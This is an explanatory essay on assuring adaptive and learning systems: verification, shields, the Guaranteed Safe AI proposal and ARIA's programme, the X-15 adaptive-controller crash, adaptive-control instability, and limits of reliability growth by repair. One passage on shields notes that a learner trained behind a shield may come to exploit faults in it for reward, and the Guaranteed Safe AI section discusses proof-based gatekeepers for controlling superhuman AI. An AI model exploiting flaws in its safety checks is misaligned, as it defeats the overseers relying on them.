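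Engineers can allow for such errors by using pessimistic values in the model. A shield that assumes braking of 4 m/s² is valid on both wet and dry roads. To cover ice, where braking might fall to 1 m/s², the car would have to stay below about 11 m/s (40 km/h) whenever it could see only 60 metres ahead. It would have to drive that slowly on dry roads too, unless it could reliably detect ice, in which case the guarantee would also depend on the detector working. The guarantee also covers only one failure mode, so a car that brakes hard for a lorry can still be hit from behind.

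Engineers can try to verify the learned network itself, but only on a modest scale. Current tools typically prove that small changes to a particular input, such as slightly brighter pixels in an image, will not change the network's answer. They calculate the range of values that each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. When the ranges are too wide for a proof, the tools split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can double with every unit they split.

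In recent rounds of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools, most networks have had between a few thousand and several million weights. One of the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has about 138 million, and the competition tests it only on changes to a few pixels. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. Besides size, another obstacle is writing the property to be proved as a formula. This is easy for "the label does not change", but nobody knows how to define "a pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

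Ammann accepts that it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid is safe, and is more hopeful about certificates. A certificate, such as the barrier function above, is a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. Researchers can train a network to find one for a system too complicated to analyse by hand. It doesn't matter how they found the certificate, because they can check it afterwards, which is much easier than finding it.

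### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to extend this approach to the most powerful AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than people, because even such an AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They expected AI to do most of the work of writing the proofs. People do not have to trust the AI that writes a proof if they trust the program that checks it.

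*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) turns this into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The braking shield is a small-scale version in which the equations of motion are the world model, the rule against collisions is the specification, and the proof that h stays at or above zero is the certificate.

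The framework requires quantitative guarantees, which may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so "guaranteed" need not mean that harm is impossible. A proof that this probability is below one in a million, under the world model, establishes that the risk is reduced but not that it is eliminated. The framework also allows verifiers that calculate such a limit with known accuracy, without a full formal proof.

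Most critics accept the proposal's logic but object to its inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather work out directly how a system might cause harm. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

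Writing the specification is as hard as building the world model. To prove that a DNA-making machine cannot produce a dangerous virus, someone would need a formal definition of "dangerous". That definition would require a model of how unfamiliar genetic sequences affect the human body, and no such model exists.

Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers should design systems whose safety people can verify, instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. Engineers can refuse to use any program they cannot verify, so they do not need a procedure that works for every program. This answers the common objection that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. He expects the need for verification and the tools for it to grow quickly, but concedes that the transition could involve great hardship and loss of life.

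Ammann adds a partial answer to the objection about world models. A monitor can compare what the system observes with what the model predicts, and raise an alarm when they diverge. This works if the divergence appears before the harm does. For example, a car's monitor can detect a wet road in time if it measures grip at every gentle stop, but not if the first sign of the wet road comes during an emergency stop.

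Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves to the world model, but moving it can be worthwhile because outsiders can test and criticise a model of how cars brake much more easily than they can inspect millions of weights. This advantage is largest where the physics is well understood and the harm is easy to define. It mostly disappears for harms such as manipulation or the loss of human control, where the world model would have to include people.

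The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has narrowed its aims. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set up the Safeguarded AI programme with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

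In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its top priority. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

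ARIA attributes these changes to AI advancing faster than it had planned for, and to the possibility that dangerous systems may become openly available whatever a gatekeeper does. None of the changes resulted from a failed proof. But the cancelled round would have been the most direct test of whether the approach works outside software, where it remains largely untested. Ammann also expects, much as her critics argue, that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to examine those more carefully.

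### The value of possibly being perfect

If every proof has assumptions that might be false, nobody can be certain that a failure is impossible. A proof can still justify a high probability that a system is perfect, and Bertolino and Strigini show how valuable such a probability is over a long period of use.

Let q be the probability that a system is fault-free. If it is faulty, let it fail with probability p in each use, independently of the other uses. A fault-free system survives any number of uses. A faulty one survives n uses with probability (1 − p)^n. The overall chance of surviving is therefore

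P(no failure in n uses) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so the chance of survival never falls below q, however long people use the system.

The table compares two products. The first certainly has a fault, but it causes a failure only once in 10 million uses. The second has a 90% chance of being fault-free, but if it is faulty, it fails once in 10,000 uses. The last two rows use the lifetime exposures from Bertolino and Strigini's airliner and car examples.

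| Number of uses | First product: chance of no failure | Second product: chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.05% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 3.6 million (airliner system) | 70% | 90% |
| 3 billion (car system) | near 0% | 90% |

The first product is a better choice than the second only up to about a million uses. To have a 90% chance of surviving 3 billion uses, the first product would need a failure probability of about one in 28 billion per use, which no practical amount of testing could demonstrate. Evidence that a system has no fault is therefore especially valuable when the system will be used many times.

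The comparison changes if the number of failures matters as well as whether there are any. Over 3 billion uses, the first product would fail about 300 times. The second would have a 10% chance of failing 300,000 times, which makes its average 30,000, though its owners would presumably withdraw it long before it failed that often. The second product is preferable if even one failure would be intolerable, or if someone can stop its use after one failure. If neither is true, the first product may be better.

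Ordinary testing therefore remains useful even to someone who is nearly sure a system is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the first flight. A single realistic test would have exposed the defect.

Strigini and Povyakalo combine the two kinds of evidence. They start with a probability that the software is fault-free, then assume whichever failure probability makes the prediction most pessimistic. If an assessor is initially 90% confident that the software is fault-free and it then completes a million uses without failing, it has at least a 97% chance of completing another million without failure and at least a 92% chance of completing another 10 million. With no initial confidence that the software is fault-free, the method gives no useful minimum, because the failure probability could always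 be just small enough for no failure to have occurred yet.

The weak point is the value of q. Bertolino and Strigini consider a figure above 90% plausible, for example, when a program is extremely simple and people have checked it at great length, or when the claim concerns a few specific failures that a proof or equally rigorous checks have excluded. Ideally, an assessor would look at how often similar proofs had missed faults in similar programs. Nobody was collecting those statistics when Bertolino and Strigini wrote in 1998. The bug counts from CompCert and the verified distributed systems provide some of this evidence, but they cover too few products to give a reliable figure for the next one.

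### A simple guard for a complex system

A moderate value of q can be more useful when engineers pair a simple component with a complicated one. Suppose that either of two programs can shut down a reactor. Multiplying their failure probabilities usually overstates the pair's reliability, as it does for aircraft parts that share a weakness. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point to experiments in which even separately written programs did not fail independently.

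Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which probabilities can legitimately be multiplied for a pair of programs. The first program is complex, and testing gives its probability of failure. The second is so simple that it may be perfect, in which case the pair never fails. At worst, an imperfect second program fails every time the first one does. The probability that the pair fails on a demand is therefore at most the first program's failure probability times the probability that the second is imperfect. If those are one in 10,000 and one in 100, this upper limit is one in a million.

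The assessor's two estimates may still share a mistake, for example if both rely on the same misreading of what the reactor needs. Burns and Littlewood argue that this is less of a problem for missed deadlines when engineers measure one program's timing and analyse the other's mathematically.

A learner behind a shield has the same structure, with the learner as the complex program and the shield as the simple one. But if developers train the learner with the shield in place, the two may no longer be independent. The learner can come to rely on the shield to correct it, or find high-reward actions that happen to exploit a fault in the shield. A failure probability measured before that training would then be too low.

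Adaptation can also worsen q itself, because each update to a learner produces a new program. If every update has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that 100 updates in a row introduce no such fault is only 37%. A fixed shield avoids this problem because the proof is about the shield, a small program that stays the same however often the learner is updated. But the system must stay within the shield's model as the learner changes. The car would leave that model if its owners began using it to tow a heavy trailer.

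## Can a controller that retunes itself be kept from going unstable?

A fixed shield limits what a learner can do but doesn't make the learner more trustworthy. Control engineers have also tried to show that a self-tuning controller will behave well without a shield. They worry most about instability, in which each correction overshoots by more than the last and the oscillation grows until something breaks. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy, 2021) traces seven decades of this work on machines whose behaviour engineers only partly know. In the early years, engineers flew self-tuning controllers before anyone could prove them stable.

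### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that climbed from dense air to the edge of space and back within minutes, so no single set of gains suited a whole flight. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains by hand. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the X-15-3's controller, the MH-96, monitored its own commands for oscillation at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It raised its gains while the oscillation stayed below a set level and lowered them when it rose above that level. High gains make an aircraft follow commands closely, and this rule kept them as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two X-15s, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

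By design, the rule also kept the aircraft close to instability. Barshi, Statler and Orr write in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the MH-96 had a known tendency to enter a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, when its gains were at or near their maximum.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. A minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment before the flight. Warning lights came on and the nose drifted slowly to the right, while ground control kept telling Adams that he was on course. He then reported a spin. Half a minute later, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 adaptive controller entered a limit cycle that drove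 the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

Investigators still disagree about how much the controller contributed to the accident. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but they trace the accident to the electrical fault. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first signs of trouble. They also think he forgot to switch the MH-96 off when he changed to manual control, and that doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts more weight on how electrical, control and instrument failures together shaped Adams's decisions.

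Dydek and colleagues treat the crash mainly as a control problem. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of its MH-96 controller and modelled the electrical fault by making one of the two wing control surfaces 80% less effective. The aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the peak and dived, and the controller entered a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

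The simulation supports only a weaker conclusion, that a better controller could have coped with one plausible version of the fault if its designers knew about that fault in advance. The 80% loss is an assumption, and the model has no pilot who might misread an instrument. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from its spin. The accident is hard to generalise from in any case. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

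### What the stability proofs promised

The modern controller in that simulation uses model-reference adaptive control. Its designers specify how the machine should respond, and the controller adjusts its gains until the machine responds that way.

A small example contains all the parts. The machine, which engineers call the plant, has an output y that depends on the command u:

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

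The controller's designers do not know the numbers −1 and 2. They choose a reference model, which describes the response they want to an instruction r from the pilot:

dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r.

The controller computes its command from two adjustable gains, u = k_r r + k_y y. If k_r were 1.5 and k_y were −1, the plant would match the model exactly. Since the designers cannot work out those values, the controller measures the error e = y − y_m and changes each gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the signal that the gain acts on:

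dk_r/dt = −r e,  dk_y/dt = −y e.

If the output is positive and too high, for example, the second rule lowers k_y, which reduces the command.

The proof that this works uses the quantity V = ½e² + (k_r − 1.5)² + (k_y + 1)², which measures how far the error and the gains are from their ideal values. Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −3e², which is never positive. V therefore cannot increase, so neither the error nor the gains can grow without bound, and V keeps falling until the error is gone. The same argument works for any plant of this form in which a larger command pushes the output up, even one that would be unstable by itself.

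By about 1980, several groups had extended such proofs to more complicated plants. This was a great advance on the MH-96, whose designers had no such guarantee. But the proofs applied only if the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's overall complexity and its relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between a command and its effect on the output. They also didn't account for outside disturbances. And they didn't guarantee that the gains would reach their ideal values, because V stops falling as soon as the error is zero, whatever the gains are.

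### The Rohrs counterexample

No real machine meets those conditions exactly. An actuator takes time to move and a wing bends slightly, and designers usually leave the resulting lags out of their equations. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and three colleagues at MIT presented a paper arguing that these omissions could be disastrous. The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues), appeared in 1985.

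They used the plant and reference model described above, but added a fast response that the controller's design ignored. In the notation of control engineering, the full plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor behaves almost like two successive lags of a fifteenth of a second each. These are much shorter than the plant's main lag of one second, but they matter at higher frequencies. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the output lags the command by half a cycle, so a correction pushes in the wrong direction.

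The loop would be stable for any negative k_y if it had no extra lags. A standard stability calculation shows that the lags make it unstable when k_y falls below about −17. The researchers started the gains at −0.65 and 1.14, well inside the stable region.

In one simulation, the instruction r was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, and the system went unstable within about 20 seconds. It stayed stable when the frequency of the wave was lowered to 8 radians per second. Forbidding fast instructions could therefore prevent this failure, but not a second one, which occurred with r held constant at 2 and a small outside disturbance, 0.5 sin 8t, added to the output. In that simulation, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation while k_y drifted, until the loop went unstable.

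The drift comes from the update rule, which multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the result over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average. The total then grows without limit, so the gain keeps moving even though the error has stopped growing.

The effect is easiest to follow in a run with r = 0 and a constant disturbance of 3. The error and the measured output are then equal, so the rule for k_y becomes dk_y/dt = −e². A square is never negative, so the gain can only fall. The table shows the drift, calculated roughly from the equations by assuming that the output settles quickly after each small change in the gain.

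| Time since the start | Gain k_y | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.65 | 1.30 |
| 24 seconds | −5 | 0.27 |
| 3 minutes | −10 | 0.14 |
| 13 minutes | −17 (limit of stability) | 0.09 |

The measured error keeps shrinking up to the limit. An engineer who tested this controller for ten minutes would see it improve throughout, with no sign in the error that it was about to go unstable. Halving the disturbance makes the drift take four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues stress that a smaller disturbance delays the instability but does not prevent it. A longer test would expose this fault, but a weak enough disturbance could delay the instability past the end of any test.

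A 1983 report with the same title concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive controllers with confidence in practical designs. The more careful 1985 version limits that conclusion to the algorithms as published, raises the question of how adaptive systems already in use differ from those algorithms, and accepts adaptation where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" can take over.

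The journal printed a commentary by the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström alongside the 1985 paper. He accepted the simulations but explained them differently. In his view, the trouble arose because the controller had to learn two gains from signals that contained enough information for only one.

### Quiet signals and sudden bursts

Suppose r is constant and the output has settled at the right value, so y = r. The command is then (k_r + k_y) r, which depends only on the sum of the gains. Gains of 1.5 and −1 hold the output at the same value as gains of 20.5 and −20, but the second pair would make the Rohrs plant unstable. While the signals stay constant, the controller's measurements are the same for both pairs. Any disturbance can push the gains along the line of pairs with the same sum.

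Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough different ways to identify all the unknown numbers. A constant signal is enough to identify one, and a single sine wave is enough for two. The variation must also be at frequencies where the designer's model is accurate. The fast wave in the first Rohrs simulation varied enough by the usual measure, but at a frequency where the lags the model left out dominated.

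An adaptive controller learns from variation in the plant's signals, but good control removes most of that variation. The Australian control theorist Brian Anderson analysed the result in *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985). The controller can hold the plant steady for a long time while noise makes its gains drift away from safe values. When the gains cross the limit of stability, the output suddenly begins to oscillate, which Anderson calls bursting. The oscillation gives the controller enough information to relearn good gains quickly, and the output settles. The signals then vary too little to learn from, and the drift restarts.

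In a chemical plant, a burst might spoil a batch but leave the controller with better gains than before. In an aircraft, the first burst could be fatal, even after an excellent record. A learning agent that stops encountering dangerous situations can lose information in a similar way.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, derived a minimum for the worst-case error that disturbances can cause in a wide class of learning rules operating without enough excitation. An engineer can choose a rule that bursts less often or less violently, but no rule in that class has a worst-case error below this minimum.

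Two decades after the dispute, Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) reviewed bursting, the Rohrs counterexample and other failures, including the unpredictable behaviour of the "MIT rule", an early method of adjusting gains. Another failure can arise because each controller exercises the plant differently, so a model of the plant may be accurate only for a limited range of controllers. If the adaptation then calls for a very different controller, the model used to choose it may no longer be accurate, and switching to it may cause instability.

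Anderson thought engineers needed explanations and remedies before they could trust the technology. He described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. It failed to do that, but it showed that the 1980 proofs gave no assurance about machines with ordinary disturbances and unmodeled lags, which almost all machines have.

### What the repairs give up

Most repairs restrict when or how far the gains may move. A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold, on the assumption that small errors are only noise. In the run with the constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop the drift at a gain of −2.5, far from the limit, but the controller would then never correct errors smaller than 0.5. The designer must also know roughly how large the disturbances can be, because if this disturbance were ten times as large, the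 error would still be about 0.86 when the gain reached −17, and the dead zone would not stop the drift in time.

Leakage constantly pulls each gain back towards a default value. If it pulled the gain towards zero by 1% of its value per second, the gain in the same run would settle at about −6. But leakage acts on correct gains too, so the controller no longer matches the reference model perfectly, even without a disturbance. During a long quiet spell, the gains slide back towards their defaults. If the plant is unstable at the default gains, leakage can itself cause a burst.

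Another repair, called projection, sets hard limits on the gains. If k_y had to stay between −10 and 0, it could never drift to −17. But the designer has to know in advance where the good gains are. A plant that lost 95% of its response to commands would need a gain of −20 to match the reference model, which would be safe for the weakened plant but outside the limits. Projection therefore removes some of the controller's ability to handle severe damage, which is one of the main reasons to use an adaptive controller.

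For a long time, nobody knew how much neglected lag a controller with such repairs would tolerate. IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists useful stability margins for adaptive systems as a problem that stayed open after the early 1980s. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of projection to solve it for linear plants whose complete internal state the controller can measure. An aircraft's controller would have to measure every quantity in the designers' equations, and a bending wing adds quantities that may have no sensor.

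The remaining option is to keep the signals informative by adding small deliberate movements, called probing signals. Åström proposed monitoring how informative the signals are (their excitation) and, when excitation is too low, either adding probing signals or switching the adaptation off. He summed up the principle as "don't fit a model to bad data". Several practical systems already did something similar.

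Probing disturbs the output that the controller is supposed to hold steady, which passengers in an airliner would notice. It also has to be strong enough to outweigh the disturbances, but slow enough not to excite the lags that the model leaves out. Rohrs and colleagues warn that even then the system may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

With these repairs, engineers can make a real adaptive controller stable, as long as the disturbances, the lags left out of the model and the plant stay within stated bounds. Operators can check some of these bounds while the system is running, such as the limit on disturbances, but others depend on parts of the plant that nobody has modelled.

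### A limit on all feedback

A cleverer learning rule might seem able to do without such bounds. Liang-Liang Xie and Lei Guo proved that for one class of systems it cannot, in *How Much Uncertainty Can Be Dealt with by Feedback?* (2000). They considered a system that moves in steps:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

Here y is the state to be kept bounded, u is the controller's command and w is a bounded disturbance. The controller is not given the function f, only a limit on how steep f can be. If two states are a distance d apart, the values of f at those states differ by at most L × d, apart from bounded irregularities. The controller may store the entire history and perform any calculation.

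Xie and Guo found that if L is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, a single feedback law can keep every such system bounded. If L is at least that large, every feedback law fails to keep the system bounded for some permitted f.

A simplified worst case without disturbances shows where the number comes from. Suppose the states seen so far cover a range of width W, and the newest one landed a distance d beyond the previous edge. The controller's estimate of f there may be wrong by as much as L × d. It does best to aim for the middle of the range, which leaves W/2 of room on either side. In the worst case, the next state therefore lands L × d − W/2 beyond the edge.

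Each excursion gives the controller data about f over a wider range, but it may also send the state further into regions where f is unknown. If the steepness L is low enough, the known range eventually covers the excursions. The excursions continue for ever when (L + ½)² is at least 4L, which for steep functions means that L is at least 3/2 + √2.

| Number of excursions | Width of the known range, L = 2.5 | Width of the known range, L = 3 |
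|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 22 |
| 6 | 29 | 105 |
| 8 | 42 | 461 |
| 12 | no further growth | about 7,900 |

The range starts at a width of 1. Even at L = 2.5, where the controller eventually stabilizes the system, the state first travels over a range 42 times as wide. A real machine may break under those conditions, so mathematical stability can still be too weak a guarantee.

The theorem applies to every possible feedback law, including a neural network of any size. More computing power does not help, because the information the controller needs arrives too late. But this is a worst-case result about a single variable that the controller can observe only once per step, so it does not show that a typical system above the threshold will fail, and it gives no failure rate.

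The limit also depends on how much the controller knows and how often it observes. If the controller knows that f is a straight line through zero and only its slope is unknown, a feedback law can cope with any slope. If a controller observes a continuously moving machine twice as often, the machine has about half as much time to change unexpectedly between observations, which lowers the effective value of L. But knowing the form of the equation is not always enough. Guo showed in 1997 that when the unknown part is a single unknown number multiplied by a power of y, and the disturbances are random, no feedback law can guarantee stability once the power reaches four.

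Xie and Guo's result rules out a universal controller that needs no prior knowledge of its plant, but it does not show that adaptive systems in general must eventually fail. Engineers can still stay below the threshold by designing machines that change gently and measuring them often.

### Stopping the learning

The simplest way to prevent drift is to stop the adaptation before the system enters service. Aviation regulators have mostly taken this approach to machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers trained models that are frozen when the agency approves them, but not those that keep learning in operation. EASA's first formal rule proposal on AI, opened for consultation in November 2025, builds on that guidance. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also separates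 "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

A frozen system is easier to certify, because its safety assessment has to cover only one version.

The US Food and Drug Administration has gone further towards allowing change. In a 2019 discussion paper, it noted that the learning-based medical software it had cleared was typically "locked" before sale. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer describes in the plan the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance covers updates made automatically by software as well as those made by people.

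Such a plan resembles projection because it lets the system change only within limits that someone examined beforehand. It also has the same weakness, since a manufacturer can plan only for changes it has thought of.

A frozen system can still fail when its surroundings change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a model that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had not changed, but the hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms.

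The small plant from the stability proof illustrates how much performance a controller can lose if it doesn't adapt. If the controller's gains are frozen at 1.5 and −1 and the plant loses 80% of its response to commands, the output settles at 43% of what the pilot asked for. An adaptive controller could restore the full response by moving its gains to 7.5 and −5.

Developers can still adapt a frozen model over months by retraining it, testing the new version and releasing it as an update. That may be fast enough for a gradual change in a hospital's patients, but a pilot who loses most of a control surface needs new controller gains within seconds.

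## Can a system be made safe by repairing each failure as it appears?

Retraining a model after it fails is a version of an old engineering method. Engineers put a system into use, wait for a failure, repair the fault that caused it and resume use. If the repairs work, failures become rarer, which engineers call reliability growth. The method needs no proof and no list of possible failures, because engineers learn what to repair from each failure. The extent to which it can lower the failure rate depends mostly on the number of different faults and how often each one causes a failure.

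### A limit on the remaining failure rate

Suppose a program contains N faults, each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, and programmers repair each one perfectly the first time it causes a failure. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper limit on the program's failure rate that can be calculated without knowing the individual faults' rates.

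If a fault causes failures at a rate λ, the chance that it has caused none during an exposure t, and is therefore still in the program, is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that exposure is

λ e^(−λt).

This is small if λ is large, because the programmers have almost certainly found the fault by then. It is also small if λ is small, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst value lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, so the most troublesome fault is one that causes a failure about once in the time the program has already run. It contributes 1/(e t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so for all N faults together

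expected failure rate after exposure t ≤ N/(e t).

A program that started with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should therefore fail no more than once every 272 hours on average. After a million hours, the limit is once every 27,000 hours. Each fault causes one failure before the programmers remove it, so the program can never fail more than 100 times in total, however long people use it.

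*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) extends the second limit to imperfect repairs. If each repair attempt succeeds with probability p, a fault causes 1/p failures on average before someone fixes it, and the expected total number of failures is at most N/p.

His example is a flight system with one dangerous fault. Engineers have a one-in-ten chance of correctly diagnosing and repairing it after each failure, and each failure has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident. If airlines ground the fleet during every repair attempt, the expected totals over the fleet's lifetime are at most ten failures and 0.01 accidents. These limits don't depend on the failure rate or the size of the fleet. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles under Bishop's other assumptions, leaving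 about a 98% chance of no accident.

Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this kind of argument and that relying on it could expose early users to more risk than later ones. The argument also works only because most failures in the example are harmless. If every failure destroyed the aircraft, the same fault would destroy up to ten aircraft on average before engineers fixed it.

Repair is also a slow way to reach aviation's threshold of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. With a single fault, the limit of 1/(e t) falls to that level after 368 million hours. Bishop puts the world's civil jets at 50 million flight hours a year, so the whole fleet would need about seven years to fly that long.

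### What the limit assumes

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that people keep using the program in the same way, that repairing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that programmers notice and correct every fault the first time it causes a failure. They argue that violating these assumptions often has a limited effect in the long run. If programmers need d failures to diagnose a fault, the limit is multiplied by d. If a repair introduces a new fault, the usual limit applies to that fault from the date of the repair.

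The researchers compared the limit with failure records from several systems, including telephone exchanges. Failures were mostly no more frequent than the limit allowed, and were sometimes less than a tenth as frequent. But nobody knew N for some of the systems, so the researchers assumed it was one and a half times the number of known faults.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) are more concerned about bad repairs, because one can raise the failure rate by any amount. They add that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without a failure. The two papers are consistent because the limit on the failure rate from a new fault is 1/e divided by the time since the repair, which is very high on the first day. An office program can tolerate failures that soon after a repair, but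 in a flight controller they could be catastrophic.

These assumptions are less likely to hold for retraining than for ordinary programming. A programmer can often correct one line without changing the rest, whereas retraining may alter millions of weights that affect everything the model does. If each successful repair removes one fault but introduces r new ones on average, the expected total number of failures is N/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. This is 2N at r = 0.5 and 10N at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

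### Too many kinds of surprise

Even perfect repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run it for about 6,400 units of time and could expect the next failure after 289 more. By the 130th, they had run it nearly twelve times as long, for about 74,000 units, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 units.

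*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two hypothetical cases to show how severe this can become. In both, a driverless car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles, which Koopman estimates is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. In the first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles.

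With 100 kinds of failure, each occurs about ten times during the test. The chance that a given kind never occurs is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. If the developers repair everything they find, the average distance between failures rises from a million miles to 22 billion.

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, each has only about a 1% chance of turning up. The developers find about 995 kinds, which leaves more than 99,000. Repairing the ones they find raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling.

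| Test miles driven, with perfect repairs | Miles between surprises, 100 kinds | Miles between surprises, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| 100 billion | practically no surprises left | 2.7 million |
| 1 trillion | practically no surprises left | 22 billion |

The ceiling is consistent with Bishop and Bloomfield's limit. For a system with 100,000 kinds of surprise, their formula allows up to one surprise every 27,000 miles after a billion test miles. That is worse than the rate at the start, so the limit is no use to the developers. Repair would eventually succeed, but only after about a trillion miles and nearly 100,000 unsafe surprises.

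Simulation can supply more test miles, but only in situations that someone has put into it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn against fixing a system until it passes a set of simulated tests and then treating it as safe. In what software testers call the pesticide paradox, the system is then free only of the faults those tests can find, and a slightly different situation may expose another.

Koopman's cases are hypothetical, and his talk put a question mark after the claim that real roads have such a heavy tail. The best-known evidence about real faults is Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM system software. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in such data caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood's *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (2007) puts the share at more than 60%. On either figure, a large share of the faults were so rare that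 a single user would almost certainly never encounter them.

If a computer had 1,000 of these faults, together they would cause an error about every five years. Repairing one would lengthen that interval by less than two days. But *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) summarises Adams's finding that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures. Repairing those few therefore brought most of the benefit, and the IBM systems were reliable enough for their users.

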